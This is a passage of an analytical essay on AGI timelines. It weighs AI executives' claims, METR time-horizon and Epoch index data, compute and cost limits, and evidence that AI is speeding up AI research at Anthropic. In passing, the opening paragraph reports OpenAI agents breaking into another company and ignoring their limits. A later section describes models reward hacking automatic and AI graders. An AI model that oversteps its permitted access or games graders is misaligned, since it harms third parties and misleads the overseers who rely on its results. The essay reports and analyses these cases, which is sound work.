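OpenAI had good commercial reasons for these delays, even though delays are expensive for a company whose rivals keep releasing models. Its agents had broken into another company, investigators were asking questions, and few customers would want an agent that ignores its limits. Managers who expected AGI in 2060 might have made the same decisions, so the pauses show almost nothing about when OpenAI expects AGI, though they are good evidence that it had a real problem controlling its models.

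OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 is weaker evidence of concern about safety than Altman's explanation suggests. He said that the company's focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. But Marcus (2026), in *The month Generative AI lost its mojo*, had already collected reports in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, partly because its advisers feared that small investors would not be enthusiastic. The company therefore already had a commercial reason to wait, though safety may have been an additional one.

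### What Amodei offered to give up

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, the use of regulation to protect the companies it is supposed to control. He proposed that laboratories first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and governments would finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

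Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators. They might find something embarrassing, but the commitment does not require the company to train its models more slowly. Slowing down would be a greater sacrifice, but it would bind competitors too, and the company in front loses least when everyone slows down. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to Tom's Guide, Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned against letting large companies use such cooperation to shut out cheaper competitors.

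None of this shows that Amodei is insincere. A leader who truly feared an arms race would also refuse to stop alone, because he would expect a less careful rival to take the lead. The proposal is about equally likely whether he is worried or calculating, so it is little evidence of his motives.

His lobbying is a better test, because he has to choose how strict a law to ask for. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes as similar to but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. Zeteo reports that Anthropic's draft would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Critics can fairly ask why a company so afraid of its own technology would want the weaker law. Anthropic may have thought it was more likely to pass.

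In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his work on AI risks went back to 2016, and claimed that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

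### People with less to sell

Commercial interest doesn't seem to explain the warnings, since many people without it are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have devoted themselves to warning about AI since 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

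Academics and prizewinners have interests too. Researchers receive more grants when their field seems important, and inventors are remembered as more important when their inventions are. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. The magazine quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that interviewers accept insiders' claims uncritically and put critics in a "sceptics box". This is a good criticism of the interviewers, but vanity is a poor explanation for Hinton's claims, since he already had a Turing Award and soon won a Nobel Prize.

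The line between insiders and outsiders is also less clear than Alexander suggests. Hinton worked at Google for a decade. Paul Christiano, another of Alexander's examples, left OpenAI in 2021, but by November 2026 he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to The Business Times. Even so, fear of AI is common among people who would gain little if Anthropic's valuation rose. The marketing theory cannot explain that fear, though it may explain why companies publicize it so heavily.

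### Hassabis on his own language

Hassabis has come closest to admitting that he chooses his words for effect. Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to move governments, economists and the public. A phrase like "foothills of the singularity" is therefore poor evidence of how close he thinks AGI is. His acknowledgement also gives some support to critics who say that AI leaders talk about AGI to influence policy.

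He did not say that he adjusts his dates for the same purpose or that he says things he doesn't believe. Doctors also speak more urgently to patients who ignore them. His dates therefore deserve more weight than his metaphors, though a date range without a probability still leaves him room for emphasis.

### Why sincere people may still be wrong

Even if the leaders of AI companies believe everything they say, their agreement might still reflect who becomes a leader. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund a founder who promises AGI in five years than in fifty.

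This self-selection can have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 engineers have seen the same evidence, and 100 of them conclude that AGI is near. If half of those 100 join AI laboratories, and only 5% of the other 900 do, the laboratories employ 50 believers and 45 doubters. More than half their staff then expect AGI soon, compared with a tenth of the profession, even though nobody learned anything new by joining.

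Mowshowitz reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2027. Without answers to the same question from similar scientists elsewhere, it is unclear whether the figure reflects inside knowledge, the kind of people who choose to work there, or both. The same problem applies to the employees who resigned in protest, because they had also chosen to work at an AI laboratory.

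Selection can greatly weaken a leader's statement as evidence. Suppose that, because of selection, the head of an AI company has a 90% chance of believing AGI is near if it really is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Even if he is honest, his statement that AGI is near has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. It would raise a starting estimate of 7% to about 10%, and one of 25% to 33%. A listener also can't multiply the ratios for several leaders who agree, because they went through the same selection and read much of the same research.

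### When the source of a claim matters

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Anthropic would profit if people believed AGI was near, but that has no bearing on whether it is. Anyone who reasons this way would also have to reject the critics' claims, which could be right despite the critics' own interests. Burry disclosed bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir in 2025, and LeCun's company is competing with laboratories that rely on language models.

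The source does matter when listeners have to take a speaker's word. Hassabis's date rests partly on unreleased models and his judgement of how they will improve. Outsiders can't inspect either, so his interests and the associates he has chosen are good reasons for caution. That caution doesn't extend to test results measured by an independent group, even if Google advertises them.

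## The argument from measured capabilities

An outsider can examine independent test results without taking Hassabis's or Amodei's word for anything. Many people who expect AGI soon rely on such results, and their argument has four steps:

1. The measured capabilities of AI systems have risen fast and steadily.
2. The chips, electricity and money behind that rise can keep growing for another three to five years.
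3. Systems that do well on the tests also do well at real work, or soon will.
4. Systems that can do most cognitive work are therefore likely by the end of 2031.

The evidence is strongest for the first step and weakest for the third.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence of rising capabilities is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, though AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The chart shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need rather than how long the AI system takes.

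METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has collected over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

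P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours. Those two figures imply that *k* is about 1, so the model should complete a 160-hour task about 9% of the time and reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. Both predictions are guesswork, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

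The time horizon of AI models has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are closer to four months.

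METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming.

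### The Epoch Capabilities Index and two puzzle tests

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, covers more subjects than METR's chart. A simple average of its benchmarks would not work, since old ones are too easy for new models and few models have taken all of them. Epoch instead estimates an ability *C* for each model, a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and a number *a* for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. It chooses them so that, as nearly as possible,

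score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

On Epoch's index, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Epoch can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. But the index's units are arbitrary and no score on it represents human-level ability, so it can show how fast AI is improving but not how far AI is from that level.

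The best score on Epoch's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 142 for o1, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI measures 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

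Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in ECI corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months. Both are close to the four-month doubling time from METR's own data. However, the rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

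Scores on some individual tests have risen much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness that included memory features OpenAI had designed. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models.

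FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The errors and the cut make the comparison inexact, but they can't explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a 5% score would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

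Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. FrontierMath Tier 4 took fourteen months.

### Extending the trend

A working month is about 160 hours, ten times Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours, so a one-month horizon is 3.3 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times that 16-hour horizon, or about 7 doublings. Starting from the 80% horizon of 4 hours adds two doublings in each case.

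| Horizon in March 2026 | Time per doubling | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | Four months | April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 16 hours, at 50% success | Seven months | February 2028 | April 2030 |
| 4 hours, at 80% success | Four months | December 2027 | March 2029 |
| 4 hours, at 80% success | Seven months | April 2029 | June 2031 |

Every date falls before the end of 2031, so people who trust the trend consider a forecast of three to five years reasonable or even cautious.

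It is less clear what a horizon of a working year would mean. METR counts only work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task. But few year-long projects are a single task in this sense. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Productivity quotes, expects "the whole concept of time horizon" to start breaking down above about 100 hours, because a month-long software project consists of dozens of smaller tasks that agents could do in parallel. Agents might therefore finish such a project well before they have a one-month horizon. Someone, or another agent, would still need to divide the work sensibly and notice when the plan has gone wrong.

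### Why the dates are fragile

A system that fails half the time is useful only if someone can spot the failures easily. Running it again doesn't always help. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would need to know in advance which tasks were in which group.

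The starting point of 16 hours is also uncertain. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings, or 15 months at four months per doubling. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 suite and relied on estimates for the rest.

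*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons allowing for errors in the human times. Plausible systematic errors could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of that size in the starting point would shift the dates in the table by only five to eight months, so the doubling time affects the dates more. An untested possibility is that METR's better programmers attempted the harder tasks, which would have made those tasks look shorter than they are and biased the measured doubling time.

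A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and o1 somewhat less impressive, because most of it fell within the easy range. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was entirely above that range and took only fourteen months, so the result makes the recent trend more impressive.

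Scores also depend on how METR treats cheating. Models sometimes get the automatic grader to accept work that doesn't solve the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs, and its staff decide how to score them. Suppose Mythos Preview solved 50% of 16-hour tasks and cheated successfully on another 15%. Counting the cheating as success would raise its horizon from 16 hours to about 30. Newer models may make this problem worse. Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted.

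### Whether chips, power and money can keep up

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta has grown by about 73% a year since 2024. At that rate, they would spend about $3.8 trillion in 2029 and $11 trillion in 2031, which is more than a third of what the United States now produces in a year. Investors might pay for two or three more years of such growth, but five seems impossible unless AI has by then made the economy much larger.

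Growth in the chips and electricity available to AI should also slow by about 2032, because 80,000 Hours expects that little will be left by then to divert from other uses. If AI used a fifth of the world's advanced chips and its use doubled every year, it would need all of them in a little over two years. It could then grow only as fast as manufacturers built new factories. In the table, the dates based on a four-month doubling time all fall well before 2032. With a seven-month doubling time, AI might reach tasks that take a working year too late to benefit from the present growth.

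Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a different reason to expect a slowdown. He thinks the gains from longer thinking time will be hard to repeat. As agents completed longer tasks, the cost of running them rose at a similar rate, and 80,000 Hours reports that an hour of an agent's work sometimes costs hundreds of dollars, about as much as a human software engineer.

Reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models, also takes a lot of computing power. A model may write hundreds of pages while attempting a problem, but the only feedback it gets is whether its final answer was right, not which page contained the mistake or the breakthrough. Ord estimates that this training may use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the earlier method, next-word prediction. Scaling it up another thousandfold would take more chips than the world has.

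Epoch has pointed out that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, which partly answers Ord. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year. If the cost of a task rises in proportion to its length, falling prices would roughly cancel the increase. But Epoch's figure is for repeating something AI can already do, whereas Ord is concerned with the cost of doing it for the first time. Together they suggest that each new ability will start out expensive and become affordable about a year later, which would delay its use more than its arrival.

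Recent prices are consistent with this. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. But cheaper agents haven't reduced the total bill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

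80,000 Hours sets out Ord's case but isn't confident that it will hold. Companies have run into diminishing returns before, first from next-word training and then from training on human feedback, and each time they found something else to scale up. The next source of growth may be AI's help with research. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR thinks this help explains most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. The second step of the argument is therefore plausible until about 2029 and increasingly doubtful after that.

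### From clean tasks to real work

By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. Critics of the METR chart suspect that the same gap between benchmark scores and usefulness is recurring on a larger scale.

METR warns that an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, unlike most real jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes other differences that METR has acknowledged. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work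 as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every automatic test and still be too badly written for colleagues to maintain. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined work outside software, including driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found exponential trends similar to those in software, though from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons doubled every four months, a domain a thousand times behind software would need ten doublings, or more than three years, to reach software's current level.

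AI models have done poorly on the latest tests of messy work. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

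Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who reviewed the evidence in July, considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI (Wiblin 2026). The best attempts he found to measure it are rather odd. They include simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real shop and café whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These trials test the right things, but each involves so few businesses that a good location or an unusually patient supplier could decide the result.

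Length alone doesn't seem to make messy work hard. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking a median of about 15 hours and $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had not planted a route for it to find. But the model could tell whether it had broken in, whereas nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is good.

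### What OpenAI's own figures show

The most useful data on real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

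Naam used this data and a similar chart from Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

If that gap stayed the same size, it would delay AGI by about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, agents would reach a working month in November 2029 and a working year in early 2031. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied.

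A rough calculation from OpenAI's published percentages supports him but also shows why optimists can read the same data differently. It treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale) and fits METR's type of curve to them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
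| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. If progress on long tasks is what matters, agents are improving at real work almost as fast as on benchmarks. If employers need 80% reliability and the short-task trend continues, agents won't be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month until about 2041.

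Two points are too few for a firm conclusion, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. The slow trend may also understate progress. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, and harder tasks would hide some of the improvement. Some requests may also be impossible to carry out. If one in ten is, a perfect agent would succeed only 90% of the time, and its measured 80% horizon would understate its ability. Still, these measurements cover the work that the AI companies most want to automate, so they are better evidence about the third step than any benchmark. They show real progress, but the agents are not yet reliable enough for people to stop checking their work.

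### Learning on the job

AI models mostly lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job through experience, as a new employee does over the first few months. A model can read notes about earlier work, but its abilities stay largely the same until its developers train it again. 80,000 Hours saw little progress on continual learning in 2025, and some people think solving it is the key to making AI much more useful.

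METR's measurements leave out most of this human advantage. The people it times are new to each task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to roughly what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. According to Naam, METR estimated that someone who already knew the project might be up to ten times faster. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might then match less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

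Longer memory could make up for much of this without a new kind of learning. An agent that can read every document and message in a company may need less time to settle in than a person would. This argument seems more convincing for knowledge that people write down than for skills such as judging a client's taste, which is why Patel's test with his video editors is a good one. A factor of ten is also only 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the present rate, if the missing ability improves along with the others, but there is little evidence so far that it will.

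### The objections of LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system trained mainly on text learns too little about how the physical world works to plan in it. One of his older arguments is that the risk of error accumulates over long tasks. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will get through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time, and its chance of completing longer tasks soon approaches zero.

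The arithmetic is right, but it assumes models can't notice and correct their mistakes, which agents now often do. It also means halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete, so steady improvements in reliability would produce the exponential growth METR has measured. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer. It is a bigger problem for Hassabis, who counts controlling a body as part of AGI, than for Amodei, whose "country of geniuses" would work through a computer.

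In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to the chart itself, because he considers human time a poor measure of difficulty. One task, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts nearly 24 hours on average. Other day-long tasks might be hard for different reasons, so a machine that could do one might be unable to do another.

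In 2025 Marcus also mocked a prediction, then popular online, that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks that take more than an hour. He seems to have been right, judging by OpenAI's figures. In March 2026 the company's agents completed fewer than a quarter of research tasks that took two to four hours. By October they completed nearly half, so the prediction may have been only a year or so too early.

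Marcus's deeper objection is that current models lack robust competence in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests a form of this competence by making a player work out the rules of a new game alone. Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't improve at this. He could fairly answer that a puzzle game still has fixed rules and a definite way to win. Herbert Simon's chess programs had the same advantage in 1957, and the results on METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's office work suggest that today's models still depend on having fixed rules and a clear goal.

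## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Much of the work of building AI has a clear goal. For example, an engineer changes how a model trains, runs the training, and compares the new model's test scores with the old one's. Current models are best at tasks with clear goals, so they may help researchers build the next models faster. If they do, anyone who forecasts AGI by extending the past rate of progress will predict it too late.

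The shortest AGI forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research. If AGI needs eight more years of progress at the old rate, it would take four years at twice that rate. If the rate then doubled again every year, it would take two years and three months. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

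### When the loop sustains itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on which effect is stronger.

If each doubling of AI capability multiplies the research a company gets done in a month by *g*, and each doubling needs *h* times as much research as the last, then each doubling takes *h*/*g* times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up by itself only if *g* is greater than *h*.

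| *g* | *h* | Months for the first four doublings | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9, 7, 5 | Rises |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | 2 | 12, 16, 21, 28 | Falls |

When *g* is 2 and *h* is 1.5, any number of doublings fits into 48 months. A limit outside the model, such as the supply of chips, would stop the process first, and might do so much earlier, because *g* has to cover all of research. If AI writes code instantly but experiments take as long as ever, *g* may be barely above 1.

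A company can therefore progress at twice its old rate without a self-sustaining loop. A fixed amount of help from AI raises the rate once. To keep raising it, each generation of models has to add enough help to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a formal model of this question for METR in July 2026, but the public data aren't enough to determine either *g* or *h*.

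### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

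METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's conclusion that the company made roughly two years of historical progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

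Accounts of the report give several other ranges because METR measured more than one kind of uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range across different ways of analysing the scores and the estimate that also includes other companies' models.

| Speed-up | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | Statistical uncertainty in the main analysis |
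| 1.1 to 2.9 | Results under different choices of analysis |
| 1.3 to 3 | True rates that would not surprise METR, given all its evidence |
| 1.4 | Estimate when the analysis includes other developers' models |

Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version of the analysis put the speed-up at around two, so 1.1 is an extreme result. The 1.4 figure is more of a problem. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. A company that is catching up can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already worked out, but it loses that advantage once it leads.

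The progress of the best models from any company matters more for the date of the first AGI than Anthropic's progress relative to its own earlier models. On Epoch's index, the best released models have improved at a nearly steady rate since late 2024, and that rate has not come close to doubling. However, companies may have better models than those they have released, and much of Anthropic's acceleration appears only in its unreleased models.

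Toby Ord also calculates from the scores that progress is only 1.4 times as fast, but his estimate allows for a one-off jump in ability with Claude Mythos. He points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings such a jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but thinks the later unreleased models rule this out. METR, which saw the computing data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

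The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, but Ord cannot examine the unpublished reasoning.

The index also consists of tasks that are easy to grade, so it measures little of the messy work on which models do worst. METR lists other possible errors in both directions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast, but further automation could speed up research more than METR allowed for. Test scores can also miss real gains. Rodriguez notes that improvement in mathematics scores has not sped up much, although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

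### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI's help Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

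Rodriguez describes the evidence that METR could publish. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that any of them could have sustained it for so long. Employees also described how AI changed their work, and one said people found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what worked. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

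The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. If a new training method had sped up progress in October 2025, Claude would have become better at programming at about the same time, whether or not it was helping anyone do research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a previous acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. The introduction of reasoning models can't easily explain METR's result, because Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, well inside the earlier period that METR used for comparison. But the previous acceleration shows that progress can speed up a good deal without AI doing the research.

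METR may have stronger evidence on causes. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

### How twelve times can become two

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how both figures could be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

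In her argument, better models come from more computing power for training and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate. To double the overall rate of progress, progress from methods has to triple, since 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2.

Researchers then need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that

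rate of finding better methods = √(labour × experiments).

Tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour if experiments stay the same, though Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks that after several months the company may need about ten times the labour to stay at twice its old rate.

The same two formulas show what smaller gains in labour would do. The table leaves out the growing difficulty of ideas.

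| Researchers' work speeds up by | Better methods arrive faster by | AI progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

If employees overestimated their gain threefold, and AI actually made them four times as fast, progress would still be 50% faster. The poll could therefore be badly wrong even if Anthropic is accelerating, and it is of little use for estimating the size of the speedup.

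A true factor of 12 would be extraordinary. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to living ten days for every day that passes outside. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI cuts that time to zero, she works only twice as fast. To become 12 times as fast, she would need AI to take over at least eleven-twelfths of her work, including most of her reading, meetings and thinking about results.

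People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. According to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR believed by February 2026 that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much. METR also gives the Slack polls little weight, partly because employees put little effort into answering them.

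Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but more code does not necessarily mean more useful work. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa 2026). This is his personal view, and some colleagues disagree. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, but models tend to write verbose code. According to the table, doubling researchers' output would speed up AI progress by only about a fifth.

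### What the companies report

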